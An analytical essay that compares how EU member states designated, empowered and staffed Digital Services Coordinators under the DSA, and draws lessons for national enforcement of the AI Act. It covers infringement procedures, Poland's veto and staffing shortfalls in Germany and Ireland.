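# The EU's Digital Services Coordinators as a lesson for national enforcement of the AI Act

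## How the two laws depend on national authorities

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, sets duties for companies that carry, store or publish other people's content online, from web hosts to marketplaces and social networks. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Both laws bind companies in all 27 member states, but leave much of the enforcement to authorities that each state must name, empower and fund.

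Under the DSA, the main national authority is the Digital Services Coordinator. Each member state had to have one by 17 February 2024. Many were late, and the European Commission eventually took five states to court. Most states then missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming authorities, and observers began to cite the coordinators as a warning. Whether the warning is a good one depends partly on what the two laws require these authorities to do and who can step in when a state has none.

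### Why a regulation still needs a national law

The EU legislates mainly through directives, which each parliament turns into national law, and regulations, which apply as they stand. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) and the AI Act are both regulations. The DSA says in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) that states should not keep extra national requirements on the same subjects, because these would affect the "direct and uniform application" of the EU rules. A web host in Lisbon and one in Tallinn therefore have the same duties from the same day, whatever their parliaments have done.

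The DSA does not specify which Portuguese office will investigate the Lisbon host, and that office needs rules in Portuguese law before it can search premises or collect a fine. Mattioli (2025) explains in *Navigating the Complexities of the DSA's Enforcement Framework* that Article 51 of the DSA lists the minimum powers coordinators must have, while member states set the rules and procedures for using them.

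A state therefore has two jobs, designation and empowerment. Designation is the formal naming of an authority for a task under EU law. Empowerment is the national law that gives the authority its powers to investigate, order and fine. The European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators* page distinguishes between the two, which is useful because in 2024 Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had each designated a coordinator but not empowered it. Ireland's parliament addressed this in a statute that is also called the Digital Services Act. Its purpose, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*, was to give effect to the EU regulation. The Irish coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

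The AI Act also depends on member states, through an older law on product safety. Under Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), member states "shall confer" on their authorities the powers of investigation and enforcement that they need. Because the state must confer these powers, an authority whose parliament has not done so is in the same position as the Czech coordinator was.

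Fines also depend on national rules. Article 99 of the AI Act sets ceilings (€35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches), but each state must lay down its own penalty rules. These can differ a good deal in form. The ninth paragraph, reproduced in *Article 99 penalties*, lets a state leave fining to its courts if its legal system works that way, as long as the effect is equivalent. An authority can therefore be set up and have the right to inspect, but have no way to get a breach penalised if its state has not adopted penalty rules.

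### What a coordinator does

Under the DSA, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large" and brings them under its own supervision. The Commission alone enforces their most demanding duties, which are to assess the systemic risks their services create, reduce those risks and submit to audits. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the national authorities. Under Article 56, the state where the company has its main establishment can enforce these shared duties only while the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

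The coordinators supervise all other companies, including smaller marketplaces, forums, web hosts and dating apps. They can request data from these companies, order inspections and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Coordinators also have a set of tasks that have little to do with catching offenders:

- They take complaints. A user who thinks a platform has broken the DSA can complain to the coordinator of the state where the user lives, wherever the platform has its offices. The coordinator passes the complaint on if another state is responsible.
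- They certify trusted flaggers, independent organisations with expertise in spotting illegal content, whose reports platforms must handle first.
- They certify out-of-court dispute bodies, to which users can take a quarrel over, say, a deleted post or a suspended account without going to a judge.
- They vet researchers. An academic who wants internal data from a very large platform in order to study systemic risks needs approval from the coordinator of the state where the platform has its main establishment.

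Supervision is divided by platform size less neatly than it seems. The Commission supervises the very large platforms, but a national authority decides which researchers get access to study them, and for many of the biggest companies that authority is Irish. A state without a working coordinator therefore leaves a gap even in the part of the system that the Commission runs.

States do not have to give all of their DSA tasks to one authority. *Digital Services Coordinators and other competent authorities in the Digital Services Act*, by Van Cleynenbreugel and Mattioli, compares the early plans and finds three arrangements. Italy gave the tasks to its communications regulator. France planned to add its data protection and consumer authorities alongside the audiovisual regulator, and Germany planned to assign child protection and data protection to bodies other than its network agency. The DSA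 does require each state to make one of these bodies the coordinator, which gives each country a single contact point for problems. The coordinator is responsible for whatever the state has not explicitly assigned to another body, and it has to keep the others working together. It also sits on the European Board for Digital Services, the advisory group where coordinators meet the Commission.

### Who does the same work under the AI Act

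The AI Act has two kinds of national authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, stresses that the notifying authority does not assess any AI system itself. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

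The AI Act extends to software the market surveillance that inspectors have long carried out on toys, lifts and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the product-safety regulation of 2019 applies to AI systems as if they were products, with some additions. Providers of high-risk systems must give the authority full access to their documentation and to the data sets they used to train, validate and test the system. To get source code, the authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have already tried testing and auditing without success. Inspectors may also do some of their work remotely.

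Each state needs at least one authority of each kind. The law sets no upper limit, and its rules on market surveillance tend to lead to more than one. Where AI is part of a regulated product, the authority that already oversees that product is normally in charge. Where a bank uses AI for its financial services, it is normally the financial supervisor. For police, border and court uses, the state must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* (2025), a count by the law firm CMS, attributes the number to the use of AI in every sector, which made a single regulator per country unrealistic. The number is little cause for alarm, since most of these authorities already existed and many will rarely handle an AI case. But it is harder to tell whether a state has named its authority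 under the AI Act than under the DSA, because the state may have named its data protection authority and not its toy inspectors.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the national plans in mid-2025, found that the draft arrangements were centralised for notifying authorities but fragmented for market surveillance.

The AI Act requires each state to make one of its market surveillance authorities the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Under the DSA, the coordinator is responsible for any task that the state forgot to assign. The European Commission's *Article 70* page does not give the single point of contact that responsibility or put it in charge of the other authorities, so a forgotten task under the AI Act may have no authority responsible for it. The state as a whole has to "facilitate coordination" among the authorities.

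The deadline for naming national authorities under the AI Act is less clear than people usually suggest. Read literally, Article 70 sets 2 August 2025 as the date for publishing the authorities' contact details. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, lists 88 duties of member states under the law and gives "no concrete time frame" for naming authorities, but adds that the relevant articles apply from 2 August 2025. The Commission treats that day as the deadline for naming them. Since the duty to name them applied from then on, the distinction makes little practical difference to a state that is late.

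National authorities share enforcement of the AI Act with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also supervises some finished AI systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which ones. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems that a company, or its corporate group, builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities still supervise the conduct of an outside employer or hospital that uses one of these systems.

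If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request through the single point of contact, and the AI Office has four months to state whether it will act. Member states still have a great deal to supervise, including AI in products and the many tools for hiring, schooling or lending from companies that rent or download another company's model.

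### Head office or point of sale

Under the DSA, the state where a provider has its main establishment (roughly, its head office) has exclusive power to supervise it, apart from the Commission's powers over very large services. A provider with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and the state where the representative is located supervises the provider. Lawyers call this the country-of-origin principle. It is attractive because a company answers to one regulator instead of 27, but as Mattioli points out, it concentrates the work in the few countries where big companies have their headquarters, such as Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

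Under the AI Act, a country's inspectors can examine any system on sale there, wherever the developer is based. The consolidated product-safety regulation from the European Union (2024) defines a market surveillance authority as one that carries out its work "in the territory of that Member State". Marcelin contrasts this with EU data protection law, under which national authorities must handle cross-border cases together through a "one-stop shop". The AI Act has no such lead authority for the systems under national control.

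Suppose a mid-sized firm has its only office in state A. It runs a job board with two million users, many of them in state B, and sells employers in B a tool that ranks applicants' CVs. The tool runs on another company's model, so the AI Office does not supervise it, and the job board is far too small for the Commission to supervise. Suppose also that the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed, already apply.

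The first example is the job board, in the case where A has no working coordinator. Jobseekers in B complain to B's coordinator that the board ignores their reports of fraudulent adverts. B's coordinator would normally ask its counterpart in A to assess the matter and reply within two months, but A has either no coordinator or one without the power to act on the request. A joint investigation does not help, because A's coordinator would have to launch it. The European Board can refer the case to the Commission, but for a platform of this size the referral only allows the Commission to ask A's coordinator to look again. The Commission can also take A to court for failing to appoint a coordinator, but this is slow and does nothing about the adverts. The firm therefore escapes supervision under the DSA throughout the EU, although B's consumer and data protection authorities keep their powers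 under other laws and B's courts stay open.

If A has a working coordinator and B has none, the board is under full supervision, and A's coordinator can act on harm to users in B. But people in B have no local coordinator to take their complaints or make a formal request to A on their behalf, and an organisation based in B cannot become a trusted flagger. These losses are much smaller than in the first case and are confined to B.

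Even if A has no market surveillance authority, B's can get the CV tool off B's market, which is more than B's coordinator could do about the job board. It can examine the tool and, under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, order the firm to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the firm does not comply, the authority can ban the tool from B's market and must then notify the Commission and the other states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must take matching measures at home. B's inspectors would still struggle to search the firm's office in A, because they would have no colleagues there to ask for help. Collecting a fine from a firm with no assets in B might also be difficult.

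If B is the state with no authority, employers there can keep buying the tool and nobody in B can stop them. If the tool is also on sale in A, A's authority may be able to help by opening its own case. The firm must then correct every copy it has made available in the EU. A firm that refuses faces a ban in A only. The other states would have to impose their own restrictions, and B would have nobody to do so.

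## Late designation and the Commission's legal action

Some real member states, like State A, had no working coordinator. When the DSA's deadline passed on 17 February 2024, Poland had not named a coordinator, and Czechia had named one that could not impose a fine. Within ten months, the Commission had opened infringement procedures, the legal action it takes when states break EU law, against 13 of the 27 members.

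### Three kinds of failure

The Commission took legal action against states that had not designated a coordinator, had not given their coordinator legal powers, or had not set rules on penalties. These failures often overlapped, since a state usually deals with powers and penalties in the same law.

The European Commission sent the first letters of formal notice to six states on 24 April 2024, 67 days after the deadline. According to its *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia* (2024), Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had no coordinator. The coordinators of Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal lacked powers, including the right to impose penalties. Each state had two months to respond.

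The Commission wrote to six more member states on 25 July. *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states* (Golunova, 2024) lists them as Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, of which only Belgium had not yet named a coordinator. The powers a coordinator lacked could be fairly narrow. The Dutch consumer and markets authority, for example, had been provisionally appointed but could not yet certify trusted flaggers or out-of-court dispute bodies.

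On 16 December 2024 the Commission sent a first letter to Bulgaria, whose coordinator lacked powers, and sent four other states a reasoned opinion, the second stage of the procedure. According to the Commission's page on the coordinators, Belgium and Poland had failed to name and empower a coordinator, while Spain and the Netherlands had no penalty rules.

On 7 May 2025, 445 days after the deadline, the Commission announced that it would refer Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice. It also sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion, giving it two months to comply. Poland still had no coordinator, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. The other four had coordinators without the necessary powers, and none of the five had adopted penalty rules.

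Czechia, Cyprus and Portugal must also have received reasoned opinions before May 2025, because the Commission cannot go to court without first issuing one. The Commission's chronology does not list these opinions. The Commission most likely sent them in the autumn of 2024, between the second group of letters and the December decisions.

### Why a fine is a long way off

Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the steps of an infringement procedure. The Commission sends the state a letter of formal notice, and the state replies. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and gives a deadline for ending it. If the state misses that deadline, the Commission may bring an action before the Court of Justice but does not have to.

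If the Commission wins, the Court declares that the state has broken EU law, and Article 260 obliges the state to comply. This first judgment normally carries no fine. To get one, the Commission has to bring a second action over the state's failure to obey it. The Court of Justice's *Judicial activities* calls this second case an action for "twofold failure to fulfil obligations".

Under an exception in Article 260(3), the Commission can ask for a fine in its first action if a state has not notified it of the laws that transpose a directive. This makes sense for directives, because a parliament can keep one from taking full effect by doing nothing. The breach is also easy to prove, because the Commission only has to show that the state has not sent in its laws. The exception does not cover regulations, which need no transposition.

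The distinction suits the DSA poorly because its enforcement also depends on national laws. Article 52 requires states to notify the Commission of their penalty rules, so a missing penalty law is about as easy to prove as an untransposed directive. But because the DSA is a regulation, punishing a state for breaching it normally takes two judgments.

Spain's case shows how slow the legal action can be. When Euronews (2025) reported on 7 May that the Commission "has taken" the five states to court, the Commission had only announced its decision to do so. It brought the action against Spain 224 days later, on 17 December 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026). The Commission asks the Court to declare that Spain was in breach of the articles on powers and penalties on 16 February 2025, when the two months in the reasoned opinion ran out, and to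 order Spain to pay the costs. A law passed after that date would not undo the breach, although the Commission could choose to drop the case. Spain does not dispute that it had failed to take the necessary measures. Actions of this kind commonly take well over a year, so any fine on Spain is probably years away.

It is much less clear where the cases against Czechia, Cyprus and Portugal stand in late 2026, or whether the Commission ever filed them. Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień*, written after a Polish veto in January 2026, is weak evidence that the three had complied by then. It described Poland as the only EU country whose coordinator had no powers, but Spain had still not passed the necessary rules a few weeks before the veto, and the article's summary makes the narrower claim that Poland's coordinator was the only one that could not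 block illegal content. Bulgaria's position after its two months ran out is also uncertain.

### Why states were late

Ordinary legislative procedure caused some of the delay. Golunova explains that Belgium's federal state and its communities, which have their own parliaments, had to conclude a cooperation agreement before the country could name a coordinator. The parliamentary summer recess then delayed the process further. Elections may have caused delays elsewhere. Portugal, for example, held parliamentary elections in March 2024 and again in May 2025, eleven days after the Commission announced the referral.

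There is little sign that regulators competed for the job, but several governments had to divide it among regulators. The Netherlands planned to share it between its consumer and data protection authorities. Poland chose the telecoms regulator (UKE), the consumer authority and the head of the broadcasting council. The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to the Polish government's 2026 bill, says that the prime minister will decide if the telecoms and consumer regulators disagree about which of them should handle a case. The memorandum defends this as a way to protect the regulators' independence, but it is hard to see how involving the head of government would do that.

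Poland is also where objections about free speech did most to hold up a coordinator's powers.

### Poland's veto and second attempt

On the day of the referral, Poland told Reuters that its bill was at "an advanced government stage", as Polskie Radio (2025) reported. Six days later, the cabinet passed a resolution naming the president of UKE as coordinator. In a reply to a member of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, a ministry presented this as a way to meet Poland's obligations quickly, but the resolution did not provide the missing powers. UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator* describes the appointment as temporary and limited to the tasks the cabinet specified.

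Parliament approved the bill implementing the DSA in November 2025, and President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it on 9 January 2026. Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026) reports that the disputed provisions would have let UKE and the broadcasting council order the blocking of content such as criminal threats, child abuse and hate speech. Police, prosecutors and ordinary users could have requested a block.

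Nawrocki called this "administrative censorship". He accepted that the internet needed regulation, especially to protect children, but objected that citizens would have to challenge an official's decision within 14 days instead of having real judicial review from the start. The government answered that the bill already protected authors, because they would receive notice, a court would review any decision they objected to, and no block would take effect before the deadline for objecting had passed. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the veto protected "paedophiles and scammers".

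The president's procedural objection had some merit, because if an author missed the 14-day deadline, the block would take effect without a judge reviewing it. Many human-rights groups had criticised an earlier draft, which gave authors no chance to respond, but the changes won over human-rights and technology experts. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, published an appeal by 132 experts in favour of the final text. Verfassungsblog's *Lost in Translation* (2026) calls the censorship concerns "unconvincing" and traces them to an American idea of free speech that fits poorly with European law. Seavon (2026), in *Poland’s DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*, also connects the veto to American attacks on the DSA as a tool for controlling speech.

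Much of the dispute over Poland's bill was about a new procedure for ordering platforms to act against illegal content. The DSA governs how platforms respond to such orders from national authorities, but it does not oblige member states to create a new procedure for issuing them. Poland could therefore have empowered its coordinator without this part of the bill, which drew the strongest objections.

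The Commission's public response was mild. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took note of the veto and encouraged Poland to go ahead with the law, according to Polskie Radio's *EU urges Poland to adopt Digital Services Act* (2026). Regnier stressed that harmonised rules were needed to protect the bloc's 450 million citizens. Brussels Signal's *Polish President vetoes government’s attempt to implement EU’s digital regime* (2026) warned that Poland could face fines, which the treaty allows but which were a distant possibility. It also reported a claim by the prime minister, Donald Tusk, that the government could avoid having to legislate.

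The government eventually went back to parliament with two bills. Rzeczpospolita's *Blokowanie treści w internecie. Posłowie opozycji mocno rozczarowani projektem* (2026) reported in July that the first dealt mainly with the authorities and their responsibilities, and the second with blocking and unblocking content. The memorandum to the first bill describes powers to inspect companies, order them to end a breach and fine them up to the DSA's ceiling. It also mentions orders to cut off access to content that breaches the DSA, so the two subjects were not completely separated.

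The first bill moved quickly. The Senate dealt with it on 6 August and asked for one change, to give the president and each chamber of parliament a representative on a new advisory council. Nawrocki had signed the law by 25 September, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026). It entered into force on 6 November 2026 (UKE, 2026), and the coordinator has since begun work, according to Telepolis.pl's *Prezes UKE z nową rolą. Możesz donosić na firmy*. The blocking rules were still before a parliamentary committee in early September.

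Nawrocki's signature suggests that he objected to the blocking procedure and not to having a coordinator with powers. The veto also explains only part of the delay. Poland's law came into force 993 days after the DSA deadline, and only the last 301 of those days came after the veto. Most of the time went on preparing the first bill. EDRi's *President’s veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026) reports that this bill followed two years of negotiations between the government and civil society.

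### What the legal action achieved

The 13 states can be compared by how far the Commission had taken each case by 7 May 2025.

| Last known step | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Estonia, Slovakia | Named and empowered a coordinator by late July 2024 |
| Letter | Croatia, Luxembourg, Sweden | Not among the states pursued in December 2024 or May 2025 |
| Reasoned opinion | Belgium | Had a coordinator on the Commission's list by March 2025 |
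| Reasoned opinion | Netherlands | Not among the states referred in May 2025 |
| Reasoned opinion | Bulgaria | Had two months to comply; outcome unclear |
| Referral | Poland | Named a coordinator on 13 May 2025; empowered it on 6 November 2026 |
| Referral | Spain | Still lacked the necessary rules in December 2025 |
| Referral | Cyprus, Czechia, Portugal | Outcome unclear |

Estonia and Slovakia complied within about three months of their letters. Croatia, Luxembourg and Sweden probably complied too, although the Commission can have other reasons for not pursuing a case. If so, a letter was enough for five of the 13 states, and a reasoned opinion may have been enough for Belgium and the Netherlands.

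The results could have looked similar even if the letters had no effect. States with a nearly finished bill would have passed it soon anyway, and the Commission would have referred those where the politics were hardest. The Netherlands, for example, already had a provisional coordinator when its letter arrived. A fair test would need a comparison with equally late states that the Commission left alone. The closest case is Bulgaria, which received no letter until December 2024. It had not empowered its coordinator by then, and it still had not done so five months after the letter.

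Poland's cabinet resolution is the best evidence that the procedure made a difference. Poland went more than a year after the Commission's first letter without naming a coordinator, then named one six days after the referral, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The ministry also linked the resolution to Poland's obligations. But the cabinet could name a coordinator on its own, whereas giving the coordinator its powers required a law and the president's signature, and took almost 18 months longer. Spain had already named its coordinator when the Commission announced the referral and only had to pass the law, but seven months later it still had not done so.

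## Staff, money and expertise

A coordinator with full legal powers can still have too few staff to use them. Germany passed a law in 2024 that empowered its coordinator, the federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The bill for that law estimated that the work would take about 91 posts, including support staff. By the end of 2025 the agency had filled 30, according to its *Activity report 2025* (2026).

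### What the coordinators started with

*Assessing the EU's Digital Services Coordinators on Resourcing and Readiness* (Nelson, 2024) surveyed the new coordinators 100 days after the deadline. Seventeen of them were existing telecoms regulators. Over the previous five funding cycles, the regulators' budgets had grown by only 4% in Spain, 12% in Germany and 8% in Italy. Ireland had instead rebuilt its broadcasting regulator as Coimisiún na Meán, which had about 130 staff and a budget of €1.46 per head of population.

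These figures cover whole regulators, most of which have many other duties, so they don't show how much the regulators spent on the DSA. The Irish budget figure also dates from 2022–23, before the DSA duties began. Dividing it by Ireland's population makes it look more generous than it was, because Coimisiún na Meán supervises platforms that people use all over the EU. The same budget comes to less than two cents per person when divided among the EU's 450 million people.

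For *From Policy to Practice*, Democracy Reporting International held three focus groups with 12 people in September and October 2024. Eight came from coordinators in six small and medium-sized states, three from civil society organisations and one from a university. Teams working on the DSA typically had 5 to 10 members, and only one had more than 20. Most coordinators had to rely on staff they already had.

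Four of the six states had not yet passed a law to implement the DSA. Some of their coordinators could not recruit or accredit trusted flaggers, and had to rely on "informal enforcement", which meant talking to platforms without the power to order them to act. In other states, budget cuts and late transfers delayed hiring. Coordinators also struggled to decide whom to hire, since the job requires a mix of skills that few telecoms regulators had needed before.

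The participants had little confidence in the trusted flagger system, partly because nobody pays the organisations for their reports. "Why would an NGO work for free?" one participant asked. Only 10 organisations in the EU had the status at the time.

The study's eight officials came from only six states, so they can't represent all 27 coordinators. None of the six was a large state, and the sample probably leaned towards late ones, since four had no law at a time when the Commission was pursuing 12 of the 27 member states. The participants were anonymous, so nobody can check what they said against their budgets, and officials have an obvious reason to say they need more staff. The study is good evidence that these problems existed in several countries in autumn 2024, but it can't show how common they were. It is also unclear whether the teams were too small for the work they had then, because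 participants said they were receiving relatively few complaints, though many worried about what would happen when the number rose.

### Germany's missing posts

Germany's coordinator was less well resourced than Democracy Reporting International suggested when it described the German and Irish coordinators as "particularly robust and well-resourced". The 2024 budget created 15 posts, and another 33 came from the Federal Office of Justice, which had needed them for an older German law on online content. After some regrading, the coordinator should have had 47.8 posts. But the 2025 budget didn't fund ten of them, and another 3.8 were lost to a general staff cut or moved to work shared across the agency. That left 34, of which four were vacant at the end of the year. The agency expects funding for the ten posts in 2026, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 budget added new ones.

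The coordinator also had trouble spending the money it did get. It had €1.7 million in 2025 for IT, software, training and conferences, but some projects could not go ahead because Germany ran on a provisional budget for the first nine months of the year.

The German internet industry's association, eco, called Germany's coordinator "significantly understaffed" in *New Tasks for the Digital Services Coordinator* (2025), even though the coordinator supervises the industry eco represents. It said that companies need guidance on the rules and that the coordinator would soon have to oversee political advertising as well.

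The estimate of 91 posts was a forecast, however, and 30 people still got a fair amount done. They opened 26 proceedings against companies in 2025, up from four in 2024. By the end of 2025 they had closed ten of these 30 cases after the companies fixed the faults, and had issued no orders or fines. An update from June 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026), gives totals of 42 opened and 14 closed, so the number of open cases rose from 20 to 28 in about five months.

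Complaints are rising too. Germany received 2,033 complaints under the DSA in 2025, almost 150% more than in 2024, according to heise online's *DSA Report*, although the German coordinator only started work partway through 2024. The Dutch total rose from 256 to 727, according to MLex's *Dutch regulator reports threefold jump in digital services complaints in 2025*. AKOS's *Letno poročilo o dejavnostih na podlagi Akta o digitalnih storitvah* reports that Slovenia's coordinator handled only 32 in 2025. A team of five may therefore be adequate in some countries but far too small in others.

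### How a shortage reaches a user

Suppose Instagram suspends the account of a user in Germany without giving the proper reasons that the DSA requires. The user fills in a form on the German coordinator's website, and an official checks whether the complaint concerns the DSA. Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the complaint has to go there. German staff translate it into English and enter it and its documents by hand into AGORA, the Commission's information-sharing system, because the coordinator's own system has no technical link to it. They did this for 237 complaints to Ireland in 2025, up from 83 in 2024.

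Irish law then requires several more steps, listed in Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Activity Report* (2025). Staff make an initial assessment of the complaint and then a further one. They tell the user and the company what they propose to do, ask for the company's views, consider them and make a final decision. Coimisiún na Meán received 322 complaints in 2024, and none of them led to a formal investigation that year.

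A shortage of staff at any of these steps makes the user wait longer, and the DSA sets no deadline for the process. The two-month limit covers only formal requests between coordinators. Even organisations with lawyers can wait a long time. *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the Irish investigation came a year after EDRi complained about the design of Facebook and Instagram. In the meantime, a Dutch court ordered Meta to change the apps, but Meta did so only for users in the Netherlands.

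The user in Germany will not get the account back this way, however quickly the officials work. Coordinators check whether a platform's systems comply with the law and do not overturn its decisions about individual accounts or posts. Users can challenge those decisions in court or before out-of-court dispute bodies, whose rulings are not binding. The delay mainly hurts other people, because a platform that suspends accounts without explanation can keep doing so.

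Some complaints may not reach Ireland. According to the June 2026 update, most complaints to the German coordinator concern very large platforms based in Ireland, yet the coordinator sent Ireland only about 12% of those it received in 2025. Part of the gap could be due to a backlog or to complaints with too little evidence to pass on.

Staffing is a weaker explanation for the lack of trusted flaggers. By June 2026 Germany had received 37 applications and certified four organisations. Another 23 applications had been refused, withdrawn or dropped for other reasons. Ireland neither approved nor rejected anyone in 2024, despite publishing guidance and holding an information event. If few suitable organisations want the status, hiring more officials to process applications will not help much, and paying flaggers might do more.

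### Would more money help?

Ireland is the best test of this, because its coordinator has had money and has grown quickly. Coimisiún na Meán funds itself largely through levies on the sectors it regulates, so it avoids the kind of budget dispute in which the German coordinator lost ten posts. It still needs ministerial approval for new staff, which it received for 98 more roles in April 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *2026 Estimates* (2026) plans for 303 staff by the end of 2026, more than twice the number in Nelson's survey. This figure again covers the whole regulator. Its digital services team had 45 people in early 2025 and was aiming for 80, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025).

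Formal enforcement was still slow to start. In 2024 Coimisiún na Meán sent platforms 18 official requests for information and contacted about 400 services about their basic duties. It opened an investigation into X in November 2025, 21 months after becoming coordinator, and investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn in December.

The Irish team of 45 received around 400 complaints in its first year or so, while the German coordinator, with 30 posts filled, received five times as many in 2025. The Irish caseload is smaller but still hard, because so much of it concerns some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to contest every step. The Irish Examiner's *Media watchdog to spend €3m on consultants* reports that Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, spent €5.8 million on legal advice and costs in 2024. That is almost as much as the €6 million that Ireland set aside for its coordinator,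 according to Democracy Reporting International, although the legal bill covers all of the regulator's work. The regulator also plans to spend €3 million on outside experts, who would train more than 70 staff and write manuals for investigators.

X went to court over how the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, deals with complaints. X argued that the regulator had acted unlawfully by referring information to its own supervisory team (The Irish Times, *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’*, 2026). In October 2026 X lost a High Court challenge to the handling of user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026). The coordinator planned further investigations while its existing ones were facing procedural challenges (Brandstätter, *Tech companies to face more Irish probes*, 2026).

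Money therefore seems to have been necessary for enforcement in Ireland, but not enough to make it quick. A poorer regulator might have lost to X or not dared to investigate it. No other coordinator combines a similar caseload with a small budget, so a direct comparison is not possible.

Extra staff in Germany or Slovenia would not remove the bottleneck in Ireland, since those countries can only send cases there, but it could help them prepare those cases better. Mattioli worries that authorities short of resources will put their own main business ahead of helping each other. The Commission can take over a case if it concerns a very large platform, as it did in March 2026 with a Dutch investigation into Snapchat. It has far more capacity than most coordinators, with 270 staff and €55 million for the DSA alone, according to figures from Ireland's data protection authority in The Story's *DPC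 looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025).

### The AI Act's rules on resources

The DSA required states to give their coordinators the necessary technical, financial and human resources, but Germany's missing posts show that this requirement guaranteed little. Article 70 of the AI Act is similar but more specific about expertise. Authorities must have enough permanent staff who between them understand AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks and the relevant standards. States must review these needs every year.

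This will be hard for 27 countries to do at once. Supervision at the point of sale should spread the work more evenly than under the DSA, but every country will then need people who can do it. The coordinators had trouble finding specialists even for social media. Many of the AI authorities will also be existing regulators with full workloads. Ireland's data protection authority, which had 280 staff and spent €29.4 million a year on all its work, expected new EU laws, including those on AI, to increase its workload massively.

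States also have to report to the Commission every two years, starting on 2 August 2025, on their authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and the Board can make recommendations. The DSA has no equivalent, since the annual report it requires from coordinators has to cover complaints and official orders but not staff. Germany's report includes staffing because a German law requires it, which is partly why Germany's shortage is much better documented than other countries'.

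The AI Act does not require anyone to publish the resource reports, however, and none appears to be public. The Commission's request for them was also rather vague. The annex to its *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a letter sent to all member states that June, contains detailed questions about which authorities each state had chosen and why, but only one sentence on resources. That sentence repeats the wording of the law without explaining what "adequate" means. A state that had not yet chosen its authorities could hardly have answered it.

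National bills are more informative. The German government's March 2026 bill for implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, estimates what each federal authority will need.

| Federal authority | New posts | Yearly cost of staff, equipment and overheads |
|---|---|---|
| Network agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | 43 | €6.2 million, plus €6.3 million to run IT systems and a test environment for AI |
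| Information security office | 13 | €2.5 million |
| IT office for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Data protection commissioner | Not stated | €1.0 million |
| Occupational safety institute | 5 | €1.0 million, from 2027 |

The bill estimates the extra cost to German public administration at about €49 million a year. Around two-thirds of this falls on the federal states and municipalities, whose inspectors already check many of the products that will contain AI. Each of the sixteen state governments will have to fund its share separately.

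These are estimates of need, like the 91 posts for the DSA. The bill leaves the details of funding to the budget negotiations of the coming years, and most of the DSA posts were cut in such negotiations. The network agency is the main authority under both laws. If it gets the same share of its AI posts as it got of its DSA posts, it will have 16 people instead of 43.

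## Whether the AI Act is repeating the pattern

Germany's AI bill became law on 29 July 2026, 361 days after the deadline for naming national authorities. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that day that it was now the country's market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office for the AI Act, while financial and media regulators would keep the sectors they already supervise. Six weeks earlier, Germany was one of 18 member states that had not named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority.

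### How far the states have got

Most states were behind from the start. Shadée Pinto's survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that on 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline, 21 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. The survey overstates the progress of the other 14, because it includes a Bulgarian plan from a minor party in parliament and a German draft that predated the 2025 election. But Pinto relied on public documents, so a government that had settled its plans in private would have appeared further behind than it was.

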